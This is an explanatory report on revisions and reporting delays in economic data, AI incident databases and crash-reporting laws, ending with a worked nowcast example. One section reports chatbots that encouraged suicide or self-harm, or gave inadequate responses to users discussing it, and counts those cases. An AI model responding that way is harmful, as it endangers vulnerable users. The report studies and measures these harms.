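Here *ν*(*i*) is the news missing from release *i* and *ζ*(*i*) is its noise. News accumulates from one release to the next, but only the first and last noise terms affect the total revision. News was the larger part of revisions to spending-based estimates of the US economy, while noise seemed to be the larger part for income-based estimates. The income-based estimates therefore have more room for correction.

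Since 2003, the third payroll estimate has averaged only 8,000 jobs above the first, although the typical gap in either direction is 51,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The CFA Institute found that from 2003 to 2025, revisions averaged +7,000 in months when payroll growth had averaged at least 75,000 over six months, and −18,000 in other months. Some of the revision is therefore predictable, but 18,000 is small compared with the typical gap of 51,000.

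### Training on final figures and acting on first ones

A developer who downloads an economic series today gets the latest vintage, in which older months have been heavily revised and recent months hardly revised. A model trained on it learns from revised figures but receives unrevised ones in use. As of July 3, 2025, the published payroll gains were 158,000 for April, 144,000 for May and 147,000 for June, an average of about 150,000 jobs a month. In the March 2026 vintage, the average for the same three months is 34,000. A model that had learned from revised data what a gain of 150,000 usually means for the economy would have misjudged economic conditions that summer.

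A detector tested on revised figures can lose all its accuracy on first estimates. For example, a detector that flags any month in which the economy lost jobs finds all five such months of 2025 in the March 2026 vintage. It would have found none in the first estimates, because October had no first estimate and those for the other eleven months were all positive.

The right adjustment depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model trained on final figures estimates that each extra point of growth raises some outcome by *β*. If revisions are news, *β* is still right on average for first figures, but the predictions are less precise. If revisions are noise, *β* is too large for first figures and should shrink to *β* × *V*/(*V* + *U*), where *V* is the variance of the final figures and *U* is the variance of the noise. In the example with four quarters, both variances are 1, so the coefficient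 should be halved.

A developer with access to vintages can avoid this calculation by training the model on the figures as they stood at the time. The inputs for July 3, 2025 would then be a third estimate for April, a second for May and a first for June, the same mixture the model will receive in use. The target can still be a final figure.

### A model that predicts the revision

Another approach is to correct the first figure before using it. A very simple correction model for payrolls has three steps:

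1. When the BLS publishes the first estimate for a month, take the latest 12 months that already have both a first and a third estimate.
2. Calculate the average revision from first to third over those months.
3. Add this average to the new first estimate, which gives a prediction of the third.

On July 3, 2025, the average revision over the 12 months from May 2024 to April 2025 was −21,000, so the model would have lowered the June estimate from 147,000 to 126,000. The June figure was later revised down much further, to −13,000 in the third estimate. The next table shows the average size of the error over each year, in thousands of jobs.

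| Year | First estimate as published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 | 123 |
| 2023 | 51 | 45 |
| 2024 | 48 | 48 |
| 2025 | 58 | 44 |

The correction cut the error by about a quarter in 2025, when every revision was downward. It made no difference in 2024, and it more than quadrupled the error in 2022. Revisions had averaged +159,000 in 2021, and the model kept adding large amounts after the large upward revisions had stopped. A developer who tested the correction only on 2025 would have trusted it far too much.

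A better model might try to recognize when the pattern of revisions is about to change. Pinheiro and Quinlan (2025), in *BLS Payroll Revisions*, found some evidence that revisions around economic turning points follow the direction of the economy and are similar from month to month. But some large revisions were not followed by a recession, and recession forecasts based on revisions did poorly on data not used to fit them. The direction of revisions can also change quickly. In its report for October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its August figure from 133,000 to 186,000 and its September figure from 29,000 to 60,000. A correction still based on the downward revisions of 2025 would have lowered both.

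Public health data are also revised after publication. The size of these revisions, known as backfill, depends partly on surveillance resources and on coordination between health institutes and governments. *Back2Future* (2021) uses patterns in past backfill to refine an existing forecasting model's predictions and to evaluate forecasts.

### Which version counts as the truth

Suppose two forecasters estimated the probability that US payrolls would grow in June 2025. A said 0.9 and B said 0.3. The first official estimate, published in July, showed a gain, which gives A a Brier score of 0.01 and B a score of 0.49. The third estimate, published in September, showed a loss, which changes the scores to 0.81 for A and 0.09 for B. The revision reverses their ranking even though neither forecast changed.

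Over many questions, such reversals partly cancel out. If people forecast the number itself and the scorer uses squared error, an unpredictable revision adds the same amount to everyone's expected score, so the expected ranking stays the same. The ranking changes systematically when someone can predict the revision. Scoring against first estimates then rewards forecasters for anticipating the agency's early errors, and a model trained on those scores will learn to anticipate them too. Its forecasts will help a trader who bets on the announcement but mislead a government that wants to know how many people have jobs.

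Forecasting questions about the same official figure can treat revisions differently. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for November 2025?* (2025) uses the rate "when first released". *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025), on the same site, asks when the rate will next reach 4.8% and also counts the first revision. Each month therefore has two chances to reach the threshold, so a forecaster should assign a slightly higher probability than if only the first release counted. A dataset that pools both questions without recording their rules mixes two definitions of ground truth.

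Studies of revisions must also choose a starting point. The Cleveland Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, measures revisions from both the first estimate and the third. For June 2025, the revision up to the March 2026 vintage is −167,000 from the first estimate and −7,000 from the third.

### Figures that never appeared

Much of the US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, which delayed the October payroll figures. They first appeared on December 16, as a loss of 105,000 jobs. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, which nobody conducted for October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that there is no October rate and that staff did not collect the data afterwards. Official tables show a dash for October, and the 2025 annual average covers the other 11 months.

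The October consumer price index is also missing. In *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the BLS explains that collecting old prices would have been costly and possibly inaccurate. To calculate the November index, it treated most October prices as unchanged from September. For rents, it carried April's figures forward to October, because it surveys each group of homes every six months. When prices are rising, this method can make the index too low. The effect on rents lasted until April 2026, when the BLS surveyed the same homes again and that month's index included about two months' worth of rent increases. A model trained on the published series would learn from a pause and a jump in rents that never happened.

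Some contracts still needed an October number. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and its rules provide for a substitute. According to TipsWatch (2025), the Treasury applied the average monthly inflation rate over the 12 months to September, about 0.25%, to the September index of 324.800, which gave 325.604. For seasonal adjustment, the BLS instead used the geometric mean of the September and November values. TreasuryDirect's *Ref CPI and Index Ratios for January 2026* (2025) lists the overall index for November as 324.122, so the BLS formula would give 324.461 for October. The Treasury's method implies that prices rose 0.25% in October, while the BLS formula implies that they fell 0.10%.

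Users of the substitute also disagreed about whether to replace it with a later official figure. The U.S. Treasury committed to keeping 325.604 for its payments even if the BLS later published an actual figure (*Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*). The financial database CRSP (2025) adopted the same number but would replace it if a revised one appeared. For inflation swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to prices, the existing fallback rules depended on whether a trade went through a clearing house. The industry association ISDA recommended the Treasury's method for all new trades, because different substitutes would have made prices hard to compare (*The CPI Quandary*, 2025).

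Prediction markets need such rules too. On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on future events, a contract settled as "No" if the official figure had not appeared by its last expiration date. For delays caused by a government shutdown, Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding Contracts whose Source Agencies may be affected* (2023) extended that date to six months after the shutdown ends. Some members objected that the terms of the price contracts explicitly required a "No" if no data were available. The extension, which still appears in the terms of Robinhood's *CPI in October* contract for 2026, helps when a figure is late but not when the agency never collected the data. Under this rule, a contract on October 2025 prices would have stayed open until May 12, 2026 and then settled as "No" regardless of how prices had changed.

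Other markets had no rule for a missing report. Struct, a site that displays market trades, lists a market on the inflation rate for the year to October 2025 that was supposed to settle on the October report. In its last trades, a "Yes" on 3.0% sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders were almost certain that the market would settle at 3.0%, even though the BLS never published a rate for October.

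Such settlements make poor training labels, even though they can decide who gets paid. A forecaster who gave a 0.9 probability that prices would rise in October 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the question defaults to "No" and 0.01 if it uses the Treasury's substitute figure. Neither score reflects a measurement of October prices, so a developer should exclude the question.

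## Counting AI incidents while reports are still arriving

Estimates of how often AI systems cause harm have to rely mostly on databases of news articles. An incident enters these databases only after a journalist has written about it and a person or a program has recognized the article as relevant. Counts for recent months are therefore incomplete, as they are for bird flu outbreaks. Incidents that the press never covers remain missing even after the delayed reports arrive.

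### Two databases built from news

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses. Anyone can submit an article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, so editors can add one without official confirmation. The editors work mainly from media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures.

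The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on software for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, which have not yet harmed anyone. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would bring official confirmations into the data.

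The two methods give very different counts. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD monitor for US incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600, of which 35% were future threats. Ledford judged 57 incidents in the entire AI Incident Database to be about labor. Ledford also warns that relying on news probably overrepresents some industries, such as entertainment.

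The number of entries in either database can differ greatly from the number of harmful events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matches rose from 2 to 12. But two of the 12 entries covered large numbers of users or chatbots, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

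### Which date an incident gets

Editors of the AI Incident Database date an incident by the event if they can, or else by the earliest harm, and otherwise use a documented fallback. They separately record each article's publication date and the date they retrieved its text. Ledford describes a bulk download from the OECD monitor that gave only a "date of creation" for each incident.

Counting incidents by publication date produces a different error from counting them by event date. A count by publication date is nearly complete when the month ends, but it shows when journalists wrote about the harm rather than when it happened, so a 2025 lawsuit over a 2023 death adds to the 2025 total. A count by event date puts the death in the right year, but it is too low for the latest months because some reports have not yet arrived, a problem called right truncation.

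Some incidents have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and that the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. It is also unclear whether to count the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

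In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before it led to an incident. They combined three databases and identified 9,001 separate incidents, but could establish when the harm began for only 4,276. Where they had both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days after. Using the database date throughout would have credited companies with an advance warning in 106 more cases, because some warnings came after the harm had begun but before the database date.

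### From counts to phases

In April 2026, a study tried to correct incident counts with methods from public health. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the AI Incident Database, which contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 articles in October 2025. The number of incidents on record for a given month is roughly a product of four quantities:

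recorded incidents = *E* × *r* × *a* × *F*

Here *E* is exposure, the amount of use, such as miles driven. The incident rate per unit of exposure is *r*, ascertainment is *a*, and *F* is the share of eventual reports that have already arrived. Policymakers mostly want to know *r*. Abraham and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They correct the latest months for delay with a nowcast, which amounts to dividing by *F*.
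2. They divide by a measure of exposure.
3. They use the number of Google searches on the topic to remove rises in reporting that come from public attention.
4. They assign each month to one of six phases, from "No Evidenced Occurrence" to "Rare Mitigated".

The first two steps leave *r* × *a*, the rate multiplied by the share of incidents that the press covers. The third step can remove only the changes in *a* that follow search traffic.

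The phases are supposed to help governments choose a response, such as passive monitoring for rare incidents or an investigation when incidents are increasing quickly. The rules use risk, which is how many standard deviations the month is above or below the series' average, and trend, which is the slope over three months. The table shows the results for self-driving cars.

| Phase | Rule | Months (of 128) |
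|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | No incidents | 73 |
| Rare Occurrence | Low risk, rising | 0 |
| Rapid Expansion | Any risk, rising | 16 |
| Endemic Unmitigated | High risk, not rising | 13 |
| Endemic Mitigated | Medium risk, not rising | 26 |
| Rare Mitigated | Low risk, not rising | 0 |

With so few incidents, a small change in the threshold can change a month's label. The average month had about 0.6 incidents, so a month with one incident was 0.44 standard deviations above average. That month counts as high risk at a threshold of 0.3 but medium risk at 0.5. Abraham and colleagues give the threshold as 0.3, but their results match 0.5. At 0.3, all 26 "mitigated" months would have been "unmitigated", and a government would have been told the opposite about whether safety measures were working.

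### Self-driving cars and California's collision record

Self-driving cars are a good test because California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) keeps an independent record. It requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions and mileage. Abraham and colleagues used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 565 articles, from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. They compared the monthly numbers with the DMV's and then assigned phases to each series separately.

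| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents per month in the AI Incident Database | 0 to 4 |
| Collisions per month in the DMV record | 0 to 22 |
| Correlation in the same month | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation at a lag of up to six months | 0.199 (database two months later) |
| Months with the same phase in both series | 15.3% |
| Matches expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.062 |

Neither correlation is statistically significant. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Some of the disagreement was inevitable, because the database had no incidents in 46 months and the DMV series never received the "No Evidenced Occurrence" label. But the phases matched in only 13 of the other 39 months.

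The study gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Eighty-five months would reach back to February 2018. The monthly range for collisions also starts at zero, although according to the text every month from January 2019 had at least one. These errors probably don't change the conclusion, but nobody can reproduce the figures without knowing which months the team used.

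The two series also count different things. The 75 incidents include a fatal Uber crash in Arizona, accidents in Teslas under human supervision, and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. None of these belongs in a record of California collisions involving self-driving test cars. Unlike the bird flu researchers, the team compared only monthly totals and did not match individual events, so the study cannot show which collisions reached the news.

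Small numbers also limit the correlation. Suppose that collisions average *M* = 10 a month with a variance of *V* = 25, and that the press covers a random share *a* = 10% of them. The expected correlation between collisions and news incidents is then:

√(*aV* / (*aV* + (1 − *a*)*M*)) = √(2.5/11.5) = 0.47

Even with perfectly steady coverage, the correlation would therefore be well below 1. The observed correlation of 0.123 is even lower, which is consistent with the differences in definition and uneven coverage.

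Cruise is the clearest example of uneven coverage. The company suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, average risk was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the press was writing so much about the company. Someone using only the news data might have concluded that the suspension made the roads more dangerous.

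### Dividing by miles

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in the use of self-driving cars, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents.

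This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The fall in the rate is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), and the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several places. A change in press coverage could produce the same result. Suppose that cars drive 1 million miles and have 20 collisions, of which the press covers 10%. The database records 2. A year later, the cars drive 2 million miles and have 40 collisions, but journalists have lost interest and cover only 5%. The database again records 2, so the recorded rate halves even though the cars are as safe as before.

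### Testing the delay correction

Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays for self-driving cars. In their curve, the logarithm of the delay is normally distributed with mean 2.84 and standard deviation 2.59. The unit must be days, which makes the median delay *e*^2.84, or about 17 days. If the unit were months, the median would be about 17 months, and the mean delay could not be 170 days, because the mean of a log-normal curve is always higher than its median.

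The correction covers only the latest six months. The share of delays longer than that is:

1 − Φ((ln 183 − 2.84)/2.59) = 1 − Φ(0.91) ≈ 18%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By the study's fitted curve, a month that has just left the six-month correction window still lacks 18% of its reports, so its count should rise by another 22%. Abraham and colleagues chose six months because 95% of the observed delays were supposedly shorter, but this contradicts their curve, on which it takes about 3.3 years for 95% of reports to arrive.

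Both may be too short because the study discards all delays longer than five years and describes no adjustment for right truncation, such as the *f*(*d*)/*F*(*s*) correction or a comparison restricted to incidents old enough to show each delay. Its discussion of limitations calls the truncation "right-censoring".

It is also unclear which delay the study measured. It subtracts the incident date from the report date but does not say whether it uses every article about an incident or only the first. If it uses every article, later ones about a trial or an anniversary lengthen the average even though the incident is already on record. And if the report date is the publication date, the calculation leaves out the time until somebody submits the article and an editor accepts it. An article that appears the day after a crash and enters the database six months later would then count as a one-day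 delay, but a nowcast has to use the six-month delay.

However, a better delay model would hardly have improved the match with the DMV record, because the correction can change at most the last six of the 85 months. Nearly all the reports for the earlier months had probably arrived, and the two series still disagreed. Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion by testing different lags, but their test is less convincing because moving a whole series by two months can't undo delays that range from a day to several years. The appendix also describes the incidents as dated by when they happened. If so, late reports add to the counts for old months and don't shift the series.

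Most of the gap comes from collisions that never become news, which completion factors can't account for. In 57% of months the database had no incidents, and multiplying zero by a completion factor still gives zero. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method could estimate a count for a recent empty month, but only up to the number of incidents the press usually covers.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI) seem to reach the database much faster. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Before 2019, the delay was often several years because people discovered cases in retrospect. After 2021, the median was one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were on record within four months.

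These figures also aren't corrected for truncation, and the bias could be substantial here because about 106 of the 296 incidents happened in the last eight months of the data. An incident also gets a delay of zero if editors don't know when it happened and use the date of the first article instead.

The correction for the latest month may be too large. The study multiplies recent counts by as much as 5. But if half of all incidents are reported within a day, about half of a month's incidents should be on record when the month ends, and the factor should be about 2 at most. A factor of 5 would turn 13 recorded incidents into 65. Too large a correction would have little effect on the phases, since the team assigns them to long periods and only four of the 43 months in the last period receive a correction.

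Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the study needs a substitute for exposure. It uses the stars that users of the software site GitHub have given to eight popular deepfake tools. A star works like a bookmark, and each one loses half its weight every 24 months. The model for the expected number of incidents *μ* in month *t* is:

log *μ*(*t*) = *α* + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*t*² + *β*₃ × searches(*t*) + log exposure(*t*)

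The adjusted risk is the logarithm of the nowcast count divided by *μ*(*t*). When Google searches for "deepfake" were one standard deviation higher, the expected number of incidents was 88% higher, but this effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.121).

The adjustment assumes that searches lead people to find and report more incidents, but serious incidents can also cause searches. The fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, which Abraham and colleagues mention, attracted enormous attention. When incidents cause the searches, the model removes part of the harm it is meant to measure. The terms *t* and *t*² also absorb smooth growth over time, so the adjusted risk shows departures from a rising curve instead of the full rise.

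With these adjustments, the study finds a lasting increase in risk from March 2022. It labels the 60 months before "dormant" and the 43 months after "endemic". The split into a quiet and an active period remained under many changes to the model's settings, but the main break sometimes moved to September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of the tools Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they attribute a surge in 2023 to Roop.

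The choice of exposure measure matters even more for the latest months. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period. In the five-period version of the model, adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the risk had really fallen, and that enthusiasm for generative AI in 2023 may have made people look harder for incidents. Without a record like California's, they can't rule this out by changing the model's settings.

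### A panel of experts

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no model of this kind can determine the phase by itself. They propose that a panel of experts declare it, using the incident data, statistical models and their own knowledge of the industry. Public health agencies made similar judgments during the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were incomplete.

According to the abstract, the self-driving case shows that such a panel can work. However, the team did not convene a panel and read the articles themselves. They left out Tesla, concentrated on California, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. They identified three turning points: the first Waymo incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision with several injuries in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023.

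They report that this reading found two of the most important changes in the DMV record. The nearest changes their algorithm detected in that record were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the Cruise events. They also analyzed the DMV data in the same paper, so this was not a blind test. Because they assumed that safety would not get worse, their method could only find changes in how widely companies used the cars, a limitation they acknowledge.

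A proper test would give the news data to experts who had not seen the collision record, ask them to date the changes and state their confidence, and score their answers against the record. The result is hard to predict. The epidemiologists who estimated Brazil's COVID-19 deaths from incomplete counts were overconfident, but experts on self-driving cars may do better because they can recognize a company's launch or suspension. Experts on deepfakes could not be tested this way because there would be no record to score them against.

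### Nowcasting proposals and raw totals in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026. There, McGregor (2026) proposed in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that researchers build nowcasts of AI incidents. McGregor, who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative and coauthored the Abraham study, concluded from that study that this was possible but "super hard".

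McGregor also presented a simpler approach, the framework by Mengesha and colleagues. Analysts using it judge only whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling between two periods. If exposure rises while harm per use falls, for example, the category is "Mitigating". Analysts use direct measurements if they exist, otherwise indirect evidence, and expert estimates if they have neither. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analysts give no answer.

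For its main estimate on chatbots and self-harm, the team combined figures on users with OpenAI's data on how often people discuss suicide with ChatGPT and how often its answers are inadequate, instead of relying on incident reports. Relevant conversations in the US rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of relevant conversations fell by almost half. After allowing for uncertainty, the model gave a 59% probability to "Mitigating", 10% to "Escalating" and 32% to no classification. This method requires assuming that other chatbots resemble ChatGPT, but it almost entirely avoids the delay in news reports.

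Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. But reporting delay still biases trends, since reports about the later period have always had less time to arrive. Analysts should therefore compare both periods at the same age, for example by using each year's count as it stood five months after the year ended.

Most totals published in 2026 are not corrected for late reports. The OECD monitor's website showed about 14,557 incidents and hazards in April, with no visible correction. This figure leaves out events the press had not yet covered, but duplicates and hazards make it too high as a count of harm. In September, Allmendinger and colleagues removed both and were left with 9,001 incidents, even after adding two other databases. The OECD's *Event Registry data* shows that the OECD also changed its collection method in November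 2024, so part of any change in the count around that date may come from the new method.

Some OECD figures give incidents as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their share of AI-related events in the news is stable. The share corrects for growing interest in AI but does not measure risk per use. If newspapers published twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if the risk stayed the same.

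Allmendinger and colleagues also report results for the first half of 2026 from data they collected in early September. If the median gap of 117 days applied to new incidents, about half of those that began in mid-May would not yet have been in the databases. They note that their last quarter is incomplete but do not estimate what is missing. Their main results are proportions, such as the share of incidents involving a type of risk that a company had never disclosed. Delays bias these proportions only if some types of incident take longer to appear than others.

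Researchers could measure the true delay by saving dated copies of a database. The AI Incident Database offers downloadable snapshots, and a series of these would show how the count for each month grew as articles arrived and editors processed them, which is enough to build a reporting triangle. This would be harder with the OECD monitor, from which Mengesha and colleagues could download only 100 results at a time.

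## Reporting deadlines and late filing by companies

News-based counts miss every incident that no journalist covers. Governments can address this by requiring companies to report incidents themselves, and several laws now do so for AI. The reporting deadline starts at a trigger, such as a company's first notice of a crash or its finding that an AI system caused some harm. The laws allow any delay before the trigger.

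Suppose a car crashes on March 1 while a driver-assistance system is steering, and the manufacturer first hears of it when the driver sues on June 1. If the law allows five days from notice, a report filed on June 6 is on time, even though it comes 97 days after the crash. If the law instead allowed five days from a finding that the system caused the crash, and engineers reached that finding on September 1, a report filed on September 6 would also be on time, 189 days after the crash.

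### Crash reports in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has required crash reports under a standing order since 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. It applies to a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

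The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It defines notice as information from any source in any form, including a news report, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. An unverified allegation is enough. After receiving notice, the company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle was towed.

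Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the month after they learn of them. A company therefore has 45 days to report a crash it hears about on July 1, but only 15 days for one it hears about on July 31. NHTSA expects about 2,615 of the 5,425 reports a year on these systems, nearly half, to follow this monthly schedule.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged for now. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the reporting period starts with an allegation because the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh. The agency declined to add independent verification, partly because that would delay the reports. The reports therefore arrive sooner than official confirmations but are weaker as labels. A developer who trains a model on them would be learning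 which crashes somebody alleged, and the automation may have had nothing to do with a crash in the data.

The 2025 version also dropped the one-day deadline that had applied to some crashes and exempted minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. A month without a report can now mean either that the company had no crashes or that its reports are late.

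If a company receives materially new information about one of the more serious crashes after filing its report, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of these reports for Level 2 systems and 4% for automated driving systems, which tend to record crashes in more detail.

### Laws for other AI systems

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since enacted laws for developers of the most advanced models. The table compares these laws with the crash-reporting order and Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

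| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Notice of a crash, including an unverified allegation | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | In force until April 2028; NHTSA plans to make it a regulation |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link between system and harm, or awareness of a serious incident | Immediately after finding a link; at most 15 days after awareness (10 for a death, 2 for some large-scale incidents) | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
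| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The 15-day limit keeps a long investigation from holding up the report. But the act defines a serious incident as one to which an AI system directly or indirectly led, so a provider could argue that it became aware of a "serious incident" only when it traced the harm to its system. On that reading, the limit would do little to shorten the hidden delay between the harm and that discovery.

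Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and in medical devices. An amendment to the act in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The article will probably have little practical effect until the new dates, and nobody can yet estimate reporting delays under it from experience.

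New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the two periods start from different events. When the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred. If the developer takes two months to do so, the state learns of the incident later than it would under a 15-day deadline that began with the first complaint. Researchers who want to measure such delays need the date of the harm as well as the dates of the trigger and the report.

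### The audit of Tesla

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an "audit query", a review of whether a company is meeting its legal duties, into Tesla's crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

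In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), with 123 report numbers attached. The numbers run from 5800 to 11020, but 65 of them lie between 9686 and 10160, which is less than a tenth of that range. The list includes four runs of seven consecutive numbers. If the reporting portal numbers reports in the order companies create them, batch filing would produce these clusters. The other numbers are more scattered, as expected from rolling reports.

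NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each crash, because a report filed months after a crash may still have been on time if Tesla learned of the crash late. It also asked about outages in Tesla's databases and faulty communication modules in the cars. Tesla had listed the source of some reports as "Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it found those crashes by searching its own data.

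That makes it hard to determine when the reporting period began. Suppose a car transmitted data about a crash in January, and no employee looked at the data until July. Tesla could say that it had notice in July. NHTSA could reply that its definition of notice covers information received in any form, including reports from vehicles, so the period began in January. The agency asked for the date the first employee learned of each of these crashes, which would help it distinguish when Tesla received the data from when an employee knew about the crash.

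A revised version of the letter, dated October 10, moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from November 6 to November 21. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA wrote that it understood Tesla to be working through "older data" in which its systems had failed to identify reportable crashes. It asked Tesla to confirm that the work was finished or to list what remained. It also asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its vehicle data do not support, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The revision dropped the first version's demand for a list of all reportable crashes that Tesla knew of from consumer claims and had not reported.

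These questions concern whether crashes are reported at all, as well as when. Repairing a data feed adds the crashes it missed. But if Tesla's practice were to set aside allegations that its own data did not support, those crashes would stay missing however long an analyst waited.

By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a finding nor a penalty. That is weak evidence of what it will decide, because these inquiries can take years. An earlier audit query, on vehicle certification, ran from March 2023 to August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025). Companies can also get more time to answer. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla five extra weeks for one question in a separate investigation, after Tesla had cited the holidays and other work. For training or testing a model on regulators' findings, the Tesla case is right-censored,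 meaning that its outcome had not been observed by the last date covered.

### What a batch does to a nowcast

A batch of old crash reports looks like a sudden surge if an analyst counts crashes by report date. If the analyst instead counts by crash date and corrects for delay, the batch can distort the correction for months afterwards.

Suppose a company's cars have 20 reportable crashes every month. The company normally reports each crash in the month it happens, but from January to May a fault in its data hides half of them. In June it repairs the fault, reports June's 20 crashes on time and files the 50 missing reports. The monthly counts by report date are 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 70, even though the number of crashes stayed the same.

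The next table sorts the same reports by crash date and applies the chain ladder's completion factors.

| Month of crash | Recorded by May 31 | Recorded by June 30 | Nowcast on June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| March | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| April | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| May | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| June | | 20 | 120 |

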